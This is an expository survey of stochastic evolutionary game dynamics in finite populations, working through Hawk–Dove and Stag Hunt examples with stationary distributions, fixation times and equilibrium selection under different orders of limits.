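The *radius* of an attractor is the minimum cost of a path from the attractor out of its basin. Its *co-radius* is the largest of the minimum costs of reaching the attractor from each state outside the basin. Glenn Ellison introduced both notions in 2000 for populations of fixed size whose rate of random experimentation goes to zero. Benaïm and Weibull instead keep the rate of experimentation fixed and let the population grow. They proved that if an attractor's radius exceeds its co-radius, the stationary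 distribution concentrates near the attractor's minimal centre.

In a given period, a large population inside the neighbourhood of such an attractor leaves with probability at most about exp(−N × radius), and one outside enters with probability at least about exp(−N × co-radius). Entries and exits must balance in the stationary distribution, so the ratio of time spent outside to time spent inside is at most about exp(−N × (radius − co-radius)), which goes to zero as N grows.

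For the pedestrians, the middle is as hard to reach from 0.8 as from 0.2, so each attractor's radius equals its co-radius and the theorem selects neither. The theorem's test is sufficient but not necessary, because with more than two attractors the stationary distribution can concentrate on one even though none of them passes.

With two strategies, as in a Stag Hunt, the costs are easy to calculate. With more strategies, finding the lowest-cost path means optimising over all possible routes, which Benaïm and Weibull call difficult in general. Sandholm and Staudigl proved the estimate of path probabilities for a model with any number of strategies, including states where some strategies have no users, which older theorems did not cover. For logit choice in potential games, they solved the optimisation problem explicitly and applied the solution to traffic congestion. Their long-run results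 are for equations with one globally attracting state, where the costs determine how rare other states are and how long the population takes to reach them. They left equations with several stable states to future work.

### Assumptions and recent extensions

Benaïm and Weibull's results require F to be Lipschitz continuous, and some common revision rules violate this. If players who reconsider choose the currently best strategy, apart from occasional mistakes, a tiny change in the population state can change which strategy is best and make F jump. Benaïm and Weibull note that such rules fall slightly outside their theorems. Logit choice removes the jump, but the more sensitive players are to payoffs, the larger Λ becomes and the weaker the bound for a given population.

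The theorems also require the random changes in players' strategies to be nearly independent of one another. Benaïm and Weibull draw one player at a time, independently of earlier draws. If a rumour occasionally made a tenth of all players switch together, that jump would not shrink as the population grew, and Kurtz's third condition would fail. Benaïm and Weibull showed that all their qualitative results hold whether players reconsider at regular intervals or at random times set by their own clocks.

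The radius and co-radius result does not apply to a process with absorbing states, such as Hawk–Dove without experimentation. Benaïm and Weibull point out that if players only imitate, and players of every strategy still in use sometimes abandon it, a single strategy eventually takes over any finite population with probability one.

*Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* studies games in which each player has an individual state, such as a balance of tokens that falls when the player uses a shared resource. A player's policy determines what to do in each state, and players occasionally switch policies. The mean dynamic has one part for movements between states and one for changes of policy. Kurtz's theorem still gives convergence over any finite horizon, and in the thesis's simulations the error shrinks like 1/√N.

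The thesis also covers infinite horizons, for players who discount future payoffs. It shows that an equilibrium of the infinite-population game is nearly an equilibrium of a large finite game, meaning no player can gain more than a small amount by changing policy. Discounting makes this possible because payoffs in the distant future, where the equation may no longer be accurate, have very little weight. The result does not imply that players who keep revising their policies will be near such an equilibrium in the long run.

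The last assumption is that switching probabilities do not depend on N. Sandholm and Staudigl allow a dependence that vanishes as the population grows, but modellers in biology often let payoffs matter less in larger populations. Chalub and Souza's *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2026) studies this case using the Moran process with two types. At each step, one individual dies at random and one reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, which is 1 plus N^(−α) times its payoff, with α between 0 and 1. The replicator equation is still the limit over a suitable stretch of time. Because there are no mutations, one type must eventually take over.

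Chalub and Souza call the two models compatible if the equation's final state determines each type's chance of taking over in a large population. For example, if the equation leads to a mixture, that chance must converge to a number strictly between zero and one. In two-player games, the models are compatible if one strategy is always better or if the game is a coordination game. If the equation has a stable mixture, they are compatible only if it is exactly half and half.

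The reason lies in a formula for the probability that a type takes over from a starting share x. Let W(x) be the type's fitness disadvantage, added up over all shares from 0 to x. The probability is approximately

∫₀ˣ exp(N^(1−α) W(s)) ds / ∫₀¹ exp(N^(1−α) W(s)) ds.

When the equation has a stable mixture, W falls until the mixture and then rises, so it is highest at one of the two ends. As N grows, that end dominates any integral that contains it. In Hawk–Dove with a prize of 1 and a fighting cost of 4, W is 0 without Hawks and 0.5 when everyone is a Hawk, so the Hawks' chance of taking over goes to zero from any starting share below 100 percent. With α = 3/4 and a start at the rest point of 25 percent Hawks, that chance is about 1.5 percent in a population of 10,000 and below 10⁻²¹ in a population of 100 million. A mixture away from one half can be compatible only if individuals interact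 in groups of more than two, and some mixtures may require large groups.

This comparison concerns only which type wins in the end, and the population may stay near the mixture for a long time before that. But the exponent in the formula contains N^(1−α), whereas in the results for fixed switching probabilities it contains N. With α = 3/4 and a population of 10,000, the exponent is only 10 times W, so chance can drive the population away from a stable mixture far sooner than one would expect from its size.

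## Hawk–Dove with and without experimentation

A population playing Hawk–Dove can stay near its rest point forever or permanently lose one of the two strategies, depending on whether players can adopt a strategy that nobody else is using. In the examples below, players compare expected payoffs against the whole population, so chance in individual matches has no effect.

### Players who can choose either strategy

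Let the prize V be 1 and the cost of fighting C be 4. When a share x of the population plays Hawk, Hawks earn (1 − 4x)/2 more than Doves on average. A player who reconsiders uses logit choice with sensitivity 4, and so picks Hawk with probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(8x − 2)),

whatever they played before. This probability is 88 percent when there are no Hawks and 0.2 percent when everyone is a Hawk. Players always have some chance of picking the worse strategy, and that is the experimentation in this model.

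The step probabilities are therefore up(x) = (1 − x)p(x) and down(x) = x(1 − p(x)), and their difference is

F(x) = p(x) − x.

At the rest point, x* = 0.335, the share of Hawks equals the probability of choosing Hawk. This is above V/C = 0.25 because at 25 percent Hawks the two payoffs are equal, so half of the players who reconsider pick Hawk, which raises the share of Hawks. F decreases in x, so there is only one rest point and every solution of the mean dynamic converges to it.

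### The stationary distribution as a product

Write μ(x) for the long-run share of time that the population spends at state x. As with the pedestrians, upward and downward moves between neighbouring states balance in the long run:

μ(x) · up(x) = μ(x + 1/N) · down(x + 1/N).

Chaining these equations from state 0 to state k/N gives

μ(k/N) / μ(0) = [up(0)/down(1/N)] · [up(1/N)/down(2/N)] · … · [up((k−1)/N)/down(k/N)],

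and μ(0) follows because all the shares add up to one. The formula is exact for every population size, as long as players switch one at a time and the process can get from every state to every other.

With ten players, up(0) is 0.881 and down(0.1) is 0.023, so the population has exactly one Hawk about 38 times as often as it has none. The corresponding ratios for the other pairs of adjacent states give the full distribution.

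| Hawks among ten players | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time (%) | 0.04 | 1.6 | 14.1 | 37.7 | 34.4 | 10.9 | 1.1 | 0.04 |

Even a population of ten players spends most of its time in the two states on either side of the rest point. A population of a hundred would have no Hawks only about 10⁻³⁷ of the time, and it would leave that state almost at once, because the next player to reconsider would pick Hawk with 88 percent probability.

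### The width of the bell and the shift of its centre

For large N, the logarithm of μ(x + 1/N)/μ(x) is close to ln(up(x)/down(x)). At the rest point, up and down both equal Q/2, where Q is the overall rate of switching, so this logarithm is zero. Its slope there is F′(x*)/(Q/2), or −2a/Q with a = −F′(x*). Adding up the logarithms of all the steps from x* to a nearby x gives

μ(x) ≈ μ(x*) · exp(−N(a/Q)(x − x*)²).

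This is a normal distribution with variance Q/(2aN). A stronger pull towards the rest point narrows the distribution, and more frequent switching widens it.

In the stationary distribution the average no longer changes, so E[F(X)] = 0. With m for the mean, the earlier Taylor expansion, now taken around x*, turns this into

0 ≈ −a(m − x*) + ½F″(x*) · Var(X),

which gives the formula from the news example, m ≈ x* + F″(x*)/(2a) · Var(X).

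For the logit players, p′ = −8p(1 − p), which is −1.78 at the rest point, so a = 2.78. Q is 2x*(1 − x*) = 0.446, and F″ = 64p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) = 4.70. The variance is thus about 0.080/N, and the mean is about 0.068/N above the rest point. The mean shifts upwards because F is steeper below the rest point than above it, so the population returns more slowly from an excess of Hawks than from a shortage.

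With ten players, the formula for the mean and the exact distribution both give 0.342. The formula for the variance gives 0.0080, while the exact value is 0.0092. With a hundred players, the standard deviation is 0.028 and the mean shifts by only about a fortieth of that, so an observer would notice the fluctuations long before the shift.

Gast and Van Houdt proved the general version for any number of variables. Let A be the matrix of first derivatives of F at the rest point. Let Q now be a matrix whose entry for strategies i and j adds up, over all possible jumps, the jump's rate times the changes it makes to shares i and j, measured in players. The covariance matrix of the population state is then approximately W/N, where W solves

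AW + WAᵀ + Q = 0.

The mean shifts by −A⁻¹(c + b)/N. The vector b is half the W-weighted sum of F's second derivatives, as in the example. The vector c is zero unless the expected change itself depends on N, as can happen when players cannot meet themselves. In the logit example, c would still be zero if players left themselves out of the population, because Doves would see slightly more Hawks and Hawks slightly fewer, and the two effects on the flow cancel.

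The theorem requires a single rest point that attracts all solutions, and it also requires F to be twice differentiable, with bounded and uniformly continuous second derivatives. A computer can check most of the conditions, but no algorithm can decide for every equation whether it has a single attractor. Where the conditions hold, the calculation takes less than a second even with a thousand variables. In one of Gast and Van Houdt's examples, customers choose between ten queues. The average queue is 2.35 customers under the mean-field equation, 2.75 under the corrected formula and 2.80 in simulation. *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* (2021) shows that, for populations whose members all differ, the correction reduces the error from order 1/n to order 1/n² in a population of size n.

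### Players who can only copy

Now change the rule so that a player who reconsiders looks at someone at random and either copies that person's strategy or keeps their own. To make the example symmetric, lower the cost of fighting to 2, so that the payoff difference is (1 − 2x)/2. A player who meets someone with the other strategy copies it with a probability of one half plus half the payoff advantage of that strategy. This probability is ½ + ¼(1 − 2x) for a Dove who meets a Hawk and ½ − ¼(1 − 2x) for a Hawk who meets a Dove. Then

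up(x) = x(1 − x)(3 − 2x)/4 and down(x) = x(1 − x)(1 + 2x)/4,

and F(x) = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)/2. This is exactly the replicator equation, as Traulsen and colleagues found for this type of rule in general, apart from a constant factor.

The mean-field equation does not reveal the problem, because its solutions converge from every mixed starting point to half Hawks and half Doves. There a = ¼ and Q = ¼, so the variance formula still predicts a bell-shaped distribution, with variance 0.5/N.

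But a population without Hawks now has none to copy, so up(0) is zero, and so is the first factor in the product formula. Both ends are absorbing, as they were for the pedestrians who never switched at random, and every stationary distribution puts all its probability on them. The population is certain to reach one of the ends, because from any mixed state there is at least some fixed probability that the next N switches all go in the same direction, and such a run eventually happens.

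### How long the mixture lasts

Let h(n) be the average number of clock rings until the number of Hawks first falls from n to n − 1. On the next ring, the number may fall, stay the same or rise. If it rises, the population first needs h(n + 1) rings to get back to n and is then no further than before. Solving for h(n) gives

h(n) = 1/down + (up/down) · h(n + 1), with up and down taken at x = n/N.

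By symmetry, only the distance from an even split matters, so the calculation can start in the middle with h(N/2) = 4 rings and work towards zero Hawks. On the way, each wait contains the previous one multiplied by up/down, which equals (3 − 2x)/(1 + 2x). This ratio rises from 1 in the middle to 3 at the edge. The last and longest wait contains the product of all of them, so for large N it grows like

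exp(N · ∫₀^½ ln[(3 − 2x)/(1 + 2x)] dx) = exp(N · ½ ln(27/16)) ≈ exp(0.26N).

Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, also derived the factor in front of the exponential, for several revision rules in any two-strategy game with a stable mixture. For the rule used here, their formula gives an average wait of 6.1 · exp(0.26N)/√N, in units of time in which each player reconsiders once on average. The table compares both estimates with the exact average wait, starting from an even split.

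| Players | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(0.26N) | 14 | 190 | 35,000 | 2.3 × 10¹¹ |
| With the factor in front | 27 | 260 | 34,000 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Exact | 35 | 330 | 38,000 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |

If everyone reconsiders once a day, one of the strategies disappears after about eleven months with twenty players and after about 400 million years with a hundred. Both strategies last this long almost entirely because of the payoffs. If players copied with probability one half regardless of payoffs, a hundred players would all use the same strategy after about 140 days.

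Extending the bell curve around the rest point to the edges gives an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.26, which is too inaccurate for this calculation. The common diffusion approximation, which replaces the individual jumps with a steady drift plus normally distributed noise, also gives 0.25. The estimated wait is then about three times too short with a hundred players and more than 100,000 times too short with a thousand. Assaf and Mobilia likewise found that their method is more accurate than the diffusion approximation unless payoffs have only a weak influence.

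Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, calculated how long a single newcomer's strategy needs to take over under the Moran process, averaging only over the cases in which it succeeds. The time grows like N ln N steps if one strategy is always better or if the game is a coordination game, and exponentially with N if the mean-field equation has a stable mixture. It is the same for both strategies, even when one is far more likely to succeed. This is because each path by which one strategy takes over corresponds to a reversed path by which the other does, and the ratio of the two paths' probabilities is the same for every pair.

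The time until one strategy takes over can be short in small populations even when it grows exponentially with population size. In another of Antal and Scheuring's examples, A earns 4 against B, B earns 3 against A, and B earns 1 against itself. As A's payoff against itself approaches 3, the stable mixture moves close to a population of only A. In small populations, one strategy can then take over even faster than it would if payoffs made no difference, and the exponential growth appears only in larger populations.

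### Which strategy survives

In the symmetric example, the two strategies are equally likely to take over. With V = 1 and C = 4, Hawks almost never take over in a large population, by the formula given earlier. If players copy by the S-shaped rule with sensitivity 4, Assaf and Mobilia's formulas imply that the wait until Hawks disappear grows like exp(0.25N) and the wait until Doves disappear grows like exp(2.25N). With twenty players, the Hawks' chance of taking over is about 4 in 10¹⁷. This chance hardly depends on the starting point, as long as the population first settles near the rest point.

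Under other rules, the equation's rest point may be a poor guide to which strategy survives. Chalub and Souza (2014), in *Fixation in large populations*, describe a game under the Moran process with a stable mixture of 75 percent A. In a large population, A is almost certain to take over. After they subtract 10 from every payoff, A is almost certain to die out, although the replicator equation is the same. This happens because the Moran process depends on the ratio of the two payoffs, which changes when a constant is subtracted, while the replicator equation depends only on their difference, which does not.

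### The quasi-stationary distribution

Without experimentation, the process is eventually absorbed at an edge, but a population of a hundred players first spends 10¹¹ units of time near an even split. The stationary distribution doesn't describe that period, but the distribution over states conditional on absorption not having happened yet does. Over time, this conditional distribution converges to the *quasi-stationary distribution*. If the process starts from the quasi-stationary distribution, the population is still mixed at time t with probability e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time until absorption, and its distribution given that it is still mixed is the same as at the start.

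A finite process has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution if it can get from every mixed state to every other and sometimes stays where it is. *Quasi-stationary distributions for randomly perturbed dynamical systems* (2011) uses this classical result, which Darroch and Seneta published in 1965, and then uses properties of the replicator equation to describe where these distributions concentrate when the noise is small. The distribution also yields the absorption time. The process can be absorbed only from the two states next to the edges, so

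1/τ = N · [π(1/N) · down(1/N) + π(1 − 1/N) · up(1 − 1/N)],

where π is the quasi-stationary distribution. Assaf and Mobilia obtained their waiting times in this way, by approximating π near the rest point and near each edge and then matching the pieces.

For the copying players, π is close to a bell curve centred on one half with variance 0.5/N, so the prediction from F′ and the switching rates is correct while the population remains mixed. The rest point is useful only if the population settles near it much faster than it loses a strategy. Near the even split, a deviation shrinks at rate ¼, so most of it is gone after ten or twenty units of time. With a hundred players, the mixture lasts about 1.5 × 10¹¹ units, and the chance of losing a strategy in any given thousand units is about 7 in a billion. With ten players, a strategy is lost after only 35 units on average, not much longer than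 the population needs to settle, so the rest point is of little use. The population also has to get near the rest point. If it starts with a single Hawk among many Doves, the Hawks die out almost immediately about one time in three.

Chalub and Souza explain the apparent contradiction between the finite and infinite models with the quasi-stationary distribution. This distribution doesn't always resemble a rest point, however. *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* (2020) studies two antagonistic populations whose payoffs are either constant or vary periodically. Their long-lasting behaviour before absorption matches neither the mean-field prediction nor a quick loss of a strategy.

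*Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2011) distinguishes a second description of the time before absorption from the first. In this one, the process restarts at a mixed state whenever it reaches an edge, and we record how much time it spends in each mixed state in the long run. The result depends on where the process restarts, and the natural choice is the state next to the edge. If the mixture is long-lived, the two descriptions should nearly agree away from the edges, because almost all the recorded time then comes from runs that settled near the rest point.

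### Which is the long run?

If players who copy others also experiment, so that each player who reconsiders switches strategy regardless of payoffs with probability ε, the process again has a unique stationary distribution. Its shape depends on how long the process stays at the edge compared with how long it stays near the mixture. Once everyone plays Dove, a new Hawk appears after 1/(Nε) units of time on average, and in a large population about two in three of these Hawks lead back to the mixture. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the waits are as follows.

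| Players | Average stay at an edge | Average stay near the mixture | Share of time at the edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87,000 | 330 | over 99% |
| 40 | 40,000 | 38,000 | about half |
| 100 | 15,000 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | about 0.00001% |

With so little experimentation, the mean dynamic is practically the same in all three cases. For any fixed population size N, a small enough ε moves the stationary distribution to the edges, while for any fixed ε, a large enough N moves it to the mixture. The prediction for small ε and large N therefore depends on which limit is taken first.

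Binmore and Samuelson found in the 1990s that the long-run prediction can depend on which limit is taken first. Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, gives a precise version for imitation in two-strategy games. For a share x of Hawks, let J(x) be the integral from 0 to x of the log ratio of the probabilities of copying a Hawk and copying a Dove. If the population size N goes to infinity first, the stationary distribution concentrates where J is largest. If the experimentation rate ε goes to zero first, it concentrates on all Hawk when J(1) is positive and on all Dove when J(1) is negative. For V = 1, C = 4 and the S-shaped rule with sensitivity 4, J(x) = 2x − 4x². This is largest at x = 0.25, so the large-population limit predicts 25 percent Hawks. But J(1) = −2, so the small-experimentation limit predicts that everyone plays Dove, although a single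 Hawk would do better than everyone else.

The conflict does not arise for the logit players. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, proved that the order of the limits does not affect the long-run prediction in two-strategy games for a broad class of rules under which players usually choose the better strategy but sometimes make mistakes. In one limit, mistakes become rare, which for logit choice means raising the sensitivity. In a population of Doves, Hawk is the better choice, so the probability that a player who reconsiders becomes a Hawk then rises towards one. Rarer mistakes therefore make it easier for logit players to leave the edge, whereas imitators can leave it only by mistake.

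The mixture can also survive among imitators without experimentation if a few players never change strategy. Sandholm's 2012 model adds at least one *committed agent* for each strategy, who always plays it. With one committed Hawk in a large population of Doves, the others meet and copy that Hawk about three times in every four units of time, and the population soon returns to the mixture. Sandholm proved that with a fixed number of committed agents, taking the limits in any order gives the same answer as the large-population limit. As N grows, these agents' share of the population goes to zero, so the mean dynamic is the same as without them. The mean dynamic alone therefore isn't enough to determine whether its rest point will survive.

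Simulations agree with the large-population answer when experimentation is not too rare. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, simulated 200 individuals playing the Snowdrift game, which has the same structure as Hawk–Dove, with mutations in one percent of births. The stationary distribution had a single peak at a mixed state. With strong selection, the peak was near the stable mixture of 86 percent cooperators. With weak selection, it was close to one half because mutations pull the population towards an even split.

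Binmore and Samuelson argued, by Sandholm's account, that people experiment and make mistakes too often for the limit of rare experimentation to suit economic models, while genetic mutations may really be that rare. But population size matters as much as the field of application. The rest point describes the stationary distribution if Nετ, the number of experiments that would occur at an edge during the average lifetime of the mixture, is far above one. If Nετ is far below one, the stationary distribution is concentrated at the edges, and the rest point describes at most the period before the first absorption. In a village of twenty imitators, the threshold is an experimentation rate of about one in 4,000, and people might plausibly experiment less often than that. For a hundred imitators, it is about one in 10¹³. A population of that size would spend its time at the mixture even if nobody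 experimented within recorded history, because it would not yet have had time to leave.

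## Stag Hunt: two stable states in the equation, one in the long run

With logit players, Hawk–Dove had a single stable mixture, so every large population ended up near it. In a Stag Hunt, the mean dynamic has two stable rest points, and the starting point determines which one a population reaches first. In the long run, though, a large population spends almost all its time near the same one, wherever it began.

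Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. If both go for the stag, each gets 3, but a hunter who tries it alone gets 0. A hare is worth 2 whatever the other hunter does. Let x be the share of the population that hunts stag. Stag then earns 3x on average and Hare earns 2, so Stag is the better choice only when more than two-thirds of the others choose it. Players who reconsider use logit choice with sensitivity 4 and pick Stag with probability

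p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(4(2 − 3x))).

The mean dynamic is again F(x) = p(x) − x. It has stable rest points at x = 0.0003, where practically everyone hunts hares, and at x = 0.976, with an unstable rest point between them at x = 0.765. As in Hawk–Dove, logit choice moves the rest point, here the unstable one, away from the state where payoffs are equal, which is x = 2/3 in this game.

### Payoffs plus entropy

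For large N, the stationary distribution again changes from one state to the next by a factor of about up(x)/down(x), which is (1 − x)p(x) divided by x(1 − p(x)). Logit choice makes the logarithm of p/(1 − p) equal to the sensitivity times the payoff gap. Hence

ln[up(x)/down(x)] = ln[(1 − x)/x] + 4(3x − 2).

Adding up these logarithms over the Nx steps from 0 to x gives approximately N times their integral. The integral of the first term is the entropy

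H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x),

so the long-run weight of state x is

μ(x) ≈ μ(0) · exp(N · V(x)), with V(x) = H(x) + 4∫₀ˣ(3y − 2)dy = H(x) + 6x² − 8x.

The approximation omits a factor that does not grow exponentially with N. Sandholm derived formulas of this kind for general two-strategy games in *Simple Formulas for Stationary Distributions and Stochastically Stable States* (2006).

The entropy term reflects the number of ways players can be arranged to produce each state. There is only one way for all of 100 players to hunt hares, but about 10²⁹ ways for exactly 50 of them to do so. If players chose at random, the population would spend most of its time near an even split. The payoff term works against this by favouring states that players reach by switching to the better strategy.

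The slope of V is ln(up/down), which has the same sign as F, so V rises along every solution of the mean dynamic. The stable rest points are therefore V's two peaks, and the unstable one is the valley between them. V is 0.0003 at the Hare peak, −2.063 in the valley and −1.979 at the Stag peak. To leave a peak, the population has to reach the valley, and the drop in V measures how unlikely that is. The drop is 2.06 per player from the Hare peak and only 0.084 from the Stag peak. In the terms of Benaïm and Weibull, Hare's radius exceeds its co-radius, so by their theorem Hare is selected in the long run.

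The table shows how long a population takes on average to cross to the other side when everyone starts at one state. In one unit of time, each player reconsiders once on average.

| Players | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Stag to Hare | 110 | 1,300 | 88,000 | 390 million |
| From Hare to Stag | 10²⁰ | 10⁴⁷ | 10⁹² | 10¹⁸¹ |

For large populations, the first row grows like 19 · exp(0.084N). Even with twenty players, the population spends about one part in 10¹⁸ of its time at Stag in the long run. But Stag is metastable. If everyone reconsiders once a day, a hundred hunters who start there keep hunting stags for about 240 years on average.

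Sandholm and Staudigl extended the formula to more than two strategies for potential games, in which all the payoffs are slopes of one function f. The long-run weight of a state x then depends on V, which is the sensitivity times f(x) plus the entropy. In their traffic example, drivers with sensitivity 4 choose among three roads with travel times 1 + 8u, 2 + 4u and 4, where u is the share of drivers on the road. The mean dynamic leads to a rest point with shares of 0.356, 0.448 and 0.196. V is 9.27 lower when everyone takes the first road than at the rest point, so that state has a long-run weight of roughly exp(−9.27N). They also found the most likely path away from the rest point, which is a solution of the mean dynamic run backwards. With three strategies there are infinitely many possible paths, instead of the single path available with two.

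### Counting mistakes

Economists became interested in this kind of calculation because many games have several equilibria and ordinary game theory does not predict which one people will play. In 1990, Foster and Young proposed adding a little noise to the evolution of the population and looking at the stationary distribution as the noise vanishes. A state is *stochastically stable* if its probability does not go to zero in this limit. Foster and Young added the noise to the population as a whole, while two 1993 papers added it to individual decisions.

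*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a model in which players sometimes make mistakes. In a simple version, each player chooses the best reply to the last period's population, except for a small probability ε of making a mistake. Suppose that 100 players are all hunting stags. If 33 of them switch to Hare by mistake, Stag is still the best reply and everyone returns to it in the next period. If 34 switch, Hare becomes the best reply and the whole population moves to it. Going the other way takes 67 simultaneous mistakes. When ε is small, the chances of these two events are proportional to ε³⁴ and ε⁶⁷, so the share of time at Stag shrinks like ε³³. *Evolutionary games on graphs* also treats the Stag Hunt as a process with just two states, everyone at Hare and everyone at Stag.

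The other 1993 paper is by Young, whose players respond to incomplete information about past play and occasionally make mistakes. In two-strategy coordination games, both models select the *risk-dominant* strategy, the one that is the best reply in the larger set of population states. When payoffs come from random matching, this is also the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either strategy. Against such an opponent, Hare earns 2 and Stag 1.5, so Hare is risk-dominant. Stag is *payoff-dominant*, since everyone is better off if all hunt stags, but this does not affect the count of mistakes.

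Mistake counting treats all mistakes as equally likely, but a logit player is less likely to make a mistake that loses more payoff. Sandholm's 2010 paper covers both cases by giving each mistake a cost c(d), where d is the payoff the player loses. The probability of the mistake is roughly exp(−c(d)/η), where η is the noise level. The cost is 1 for uniform mistakes, d for logit choice and d²/4 for probit choice, in which normally distributed shocks perturb the payoffs. For each strategy in a coordination game, we add up the costs over the states where that strategy is better. The long-run state is the one where everyone plays the strategy with the larger total.

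The selected state can depend on how players make mistakes. In one of Sandholm's examples, strategy 0 is better by 1 point until two-thirds of the population play strategy 1, and strategy 1 is better by k points beyond that. With uniform mistakes, strategy 0 is selected for every k, because it is better over two-thirds of the range. Under logit choice, the size of the advantage also matters. The comparison is between 2/3 and k/3, so strategy 1 is selected if k exceeds 2. Under probit choice, k² replaces k, so strategy 1 is selected if k exceeds about 1.41.

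Sandholm proved that a strategy is selected under every rule in this class if and only if it is *stochastically dominant*, meaning that for every a ≥ 0, its payoff advantage exceeds a in at least as many states as its rival's does. Random matching makes payoffs linear in x, so risk dominance implies stochastic dominance. Uniform mistakes, logit choice and probit choice therefore all select Hare in our Stag Hunt.

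But the class excludes rules whose mistake rate depends on the state in other ways. As Sandholm recounts, Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996 that no general selection result holds if this dependence can be arbitrary. In the Stag Hunt with 100 players, suppose people make mistakes with probability ε at Hare but only ε³ at Stag, perhaps because they are more careful when they have more to lose. The probability of leaving Stag is then of order ε¹⁰², while that of leaving Hare is of order ε⁶⁷, so Stag becomes the selected state.

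### Rare mistakes or many players

We have so far taken two different limits. The calculation with V kept the noise fixed and made the population large, while the counting of mistakes kept the population fixed and made the noise small. For logit choice in the Stag Hunt, both limits select Hare, and symmetry explains why. Entropy is the same at x and 1 − x, so it cancels when we compare a state with its mirror image. For sensitivity β and x below one half, what remains is

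V(x) − V(1 − x) = β(1 − 2x)/2,

which is positive for every β. The highest peak is therefore always on the Hare side, however noisy the choices are. Sandholm's 2010 theorem also covers limits in which noise vanishes and the population grows at the same time.

The two limits still give very different waiting times unless the noise is small. *Large Deviations and Stochastic Stability in the Small Noise Double Limit, I* (Sandholm and Staudigl, 2014) first takes the noise to zero and then lets the population grow. The barriers then depend only on payoffs, because entropy drops out. The barrier at Stag becomes β/6 per player, which is 0.67 at β = 4 instead of 0.084. With 100 players, the wait would be about 10²⁹ units instead of 88,000. At β = 20, the barrier is 2.7 and the approximation β/6 gives 3.3, so the estimate improves only slowly as players become more precise.

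In this work, it is an open question how often the two orders agree when there are more than two strategies and several stable states. Based on the two-strategy theorem and their own preliminary analysis, Sandholm and Staudigl (2018) expected agreement in typical cases for rules under which players usually choose the best strategy.

In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) found that, under imitation, whether the order of limits matters depends on the game. Their players have an aspiration level. A player who reconsiders abandons the current strategy if its average payoff plus a random shock falls below that level, and then copies a randomly chosen person, with rare errors. Unlike in Hawk–Dove, both orders of limits select the same equilibrium in games with two strict equilibria, such as the Stag Hunt, though not necessarily the risk-dominant one.

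Suppose that the hunters aspire to a payoff of 1.5 and that the shocks are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. A strategy with average payoff π then loses a player who reconsiders with probability 1 − π/3, which is 1 − x for Stag and one-third for Hare. The population moves up with probability x(1 − x)/3 and down with probability x(1 − x)(1 − x). The factor x(1 − x) cancels from the ratio, so entropy plays no role, and the weight of Stag relative to Hare is about

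exp(N · ∫₀¹ ln[(1/3)/(1 − x)]dx) = exp(−0.10N).

Hare is the long-run state, though by a much smaller margin than under logit choice. If a hare is worth 1.8 instead of 2, the exponent is +0.08N and Stag becomes the long-run state, although Hare is still the best reply until 60 percent of the others hunt stags. The first steps away from Stag are especially unlikely, because hunters almost never abandon it when very few others play Hare. Binmore and Samuelson explain the difference from the mistake-counting model in similar terms. In that model, only the width of the basin of attraction matters, because the population jumps across it at once. Muddlers have to cross it step by step against the expected motion, so the strength of that motion matters too.

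The order of limits can also matter in a Stag Hunt if players judge strategies by the results of actual matches. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's 1996 model, players meet in random pairs and then adopt whichever strategy did better on average. When everyone hunts hares, two players who switch to Stag by mistake may meet each other. They then get 3 each while everyone else gets 2, so all the others copy them. To leave Stag, more than a quarter of the population must switch to Hare by mistake, and they must all meet stag hunters. With 100 players, it therefore takes 2 mistakes to leave Hare and 26 to leave Stag, so the population almost always plays Stag in the long run as mistakes become vanishingly rare.

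In a large population with a fixed rate of mistakes, such lucky meetings average out, so Stag earns close to 3x and the two-thirds threshold applies again. For random matching, *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* likewise shows that at any low but fixed noise level, only a small fraction of a large enough population plays the efficient strategy in the long run. If the noise then decreases while the population stays the same size, the population changes equilibrium again, as *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* describes. The same population may therefore end up mostly playing Hare or mostly playing Stag, depending on whether N is large relative to how rare mistakes are.

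### Is the selected state ever reached?

The main objection to equilibrium selection is the time it takes. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008), Ellison noted in 1993 that random errors can take an incredibly long time to move a population from one equilibrium to another. Binmore and Samuelson give an example with 100 players and the same proportions as our Stag Hunt, where the risk-dominant strategy becomes the best reply once about a third of a player's opponents choose it. With a mistake rate of 0.001, the expected wait in the mistake-counting model is 1.7 × 10⁷² periods. Halving the mistake rate makes the wait about 2³³ (more than 8 billion) times longer.

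Binmore and Samuelson distinguish four time spans. In the short run, a population stays near its starting point, and in the medium run it begins to respond to payoffs. In the long run it may reach an equilibrium, which depends on where it started. In the ultralong run, shocks move it between equilibria often enough that the starting point stops mattering. The mean dynamic describes the first three spans in a large population, and the stationary distribution describes the last. If a hundred logit hunters have been meeting for ten years, it is more useful to predict Stag or Hare from their first hunts than from the stationary distribution, which puts nearly all its weight on Hare.

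One reply to the objection is that the waiting time depends heavily on the model. In Binmore and Samuelson's example, the wait is about 3 × 10⁵ because a single mistake is enough to move the population out of a uniform state, and noisy imitation can then carry it to the other uniform state. When mistakes are very rare, halving their rate only doubles the wait. But at a fixed level of noise, the time imitators need still grows exponentially with the population. For the hunters who aspire to 1.5, with a hare worth 2, the wait to leave Stag grows like exp(N/3).

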